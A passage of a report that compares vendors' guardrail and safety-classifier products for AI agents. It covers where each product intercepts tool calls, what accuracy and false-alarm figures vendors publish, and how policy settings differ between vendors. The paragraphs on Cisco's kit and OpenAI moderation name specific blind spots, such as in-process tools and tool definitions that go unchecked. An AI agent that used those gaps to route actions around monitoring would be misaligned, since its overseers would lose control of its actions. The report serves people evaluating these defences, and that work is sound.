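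Since June 2026, AWS has also offered these checks at a gateway outside the agent's code. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway can evaluate the input of every call to a tool, another agent or a model, and the output of every authorised action. This design is more reliable because it doesn't depend on developers remembering to add a check to each tool, but it covers only calls that go through the gateway.

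Cisco offers both a gateway and a software kit. After a developer adds one line of code, the kit rewrites the libraries the agent uses to call models and MCP servers, so that every such call is inspected. Cisco lists nine supported services and libraries, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Mistral. A tool that runs as an ordinary function inside the agent's program makes no MCP call, so Cisco could inspect it only through the model's requests and replies. Customers can also list the tools an agent may use, but that list can't block the email to a stranger while allowing the one to Priya, because both use the same tool.

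OpenAI's moderation service reads the arguments and results of tool calls but not the tools' names, descriptions or schemas. It would therefore be unable to distinguish the paired trajectories in Jiao and Anderson's experiment, which differed only in a tool's definition. The service's 13 categories also omit prompt injection and unauthorised actions, so it would not flag an ordinary email for being sent to the wrong person.

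### What vendors publish about accuracy

Meta's in-house tests of Llama Guard 4 provide the most useful figures because they include false alarms. The tests cover AI models' replies.

| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

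If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and Llama Guard 4 performs as it did on single images in Meta's own test, fewer than one in 200 of its flags would be correct. The harmless cases in that test may be harder to classify than everyday traffic, so the false alarm rate in real use could be lower.

Anyone can download Llama Guard 4, so people outside Meta have also tested it. Zhenhao Zhu and colleagues measured an average F1 on images very close to Meta's result for single images, though they used different data and tested it on users' requests.

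OpenAI publishes scores for text but none for images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of harmful items in the test, which OpenAI doesn't state, so it is hard to tell how good 0.637 is. The tests date from September 2024, although the document is from June 2026.

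*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry leading safeguards* (AWS, 2025) claims that the filters block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. This is a best-case figure, and readers need the false alarm rate to judge it.

The other vendors say less about how well their products perform. Google's overview describes the false alarm risk of its three confidence settings as "very low", "moderate" and "high", without numbers. Cisco's data sheet advertises tests with more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories, but this count reflects the breadth of the tests, not how many attacks Cisco's guardrails stop. Zenity's *Securing homegrown agents in runtime* reports that early users of its add-on for Foundry could block prompt injections as agents invoked tools, but this doesn't show how often the blocking works. Microsoft names the eight languages in which it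 trained and tested its content safety models and advises customers to run their own tests.

That advice applies to every hosted service, because a provider can change the detector without the customer doing anything. AWS automatically updates the models behind its safeguards, according to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, and OpenAI warns that its upgrades may force customers to recalibrate their thresholds. An outside test of a hosted guardrail can therefore go out of date at any time. A downloaded copy of Llama Guard 4 or Shieldstral changes only when the customer replaces it.

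### What each product unifies

A product could unify the interception point, the policy or the detector. The products that come closest to a single detector leave the customer to handle interception and policy.

| Product | Detectors | Works with other companies' models | Accuracy figures | What it unifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | Several | Models that Azure sells | None in the guardrail overview | Interception and policy, within Foundry |
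| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Several | Yes | "Up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content | Policy, and interception with the gateway |
| Google Model Armor | Several | Yes | None in the overview | Policy |
| OpenAI moderation | One | Yes | Text only | Detector, for text and images |
| Llama Guard 4 | One | Yes | Detection and false alarm rates | Detector, for text and images |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | One | Yes | Scores in Mistral's paper | Detector, for text and images |
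| Cisco AI Defense | Not stated | Yes | None in the data sheet | Interception and policy |

OpenAI's classifier is a single model for text and images, built on GPT-4o, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. But more than half its categories work only on text, so it doesn't apply the same rules to both. Llama Guard 4 has a smaller gap of the same kind, since its category for abuse of code-running tools covers only text.

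Model Armor unifies policy through "floor settings", minimum requirements that apply to every configuration in a company's project. But a policy written for one vendor doesn't carry over to another, even when the settings have the same names. On Bedrock, setting a violence filter to "High" blocks the most content. On Model Armor, "High" flags only content that the service is nearly certain about, and on Foundry it flags only the most severe content. A company that copied "High" from Bedrock to either of the others would go from the strictest setting to the most lenient. As of June, Microsoft's documentation confusingly called Foundry's "Low" setting, which flags the most content, "least restrictive".

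AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an API that runs a single safeguard at any step of an agent's work and returns numeric severity and confidence scores. A developer can then set one threshold for the user's request and another for web pages.

The Agent Control Specification goes further towards a policy that works across vendors, because its checks can use any classifier, AI judge or custom filter, according to Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026). Whoever writes the policy file still has to learn what each detector's scores mean. Microsoft's June documentation limited the Foundry guardrails to agents built in its own Agent Service, but by November 2026 the company was also offering controls on agents' inputs, outputs and tool calls outside Foundry.
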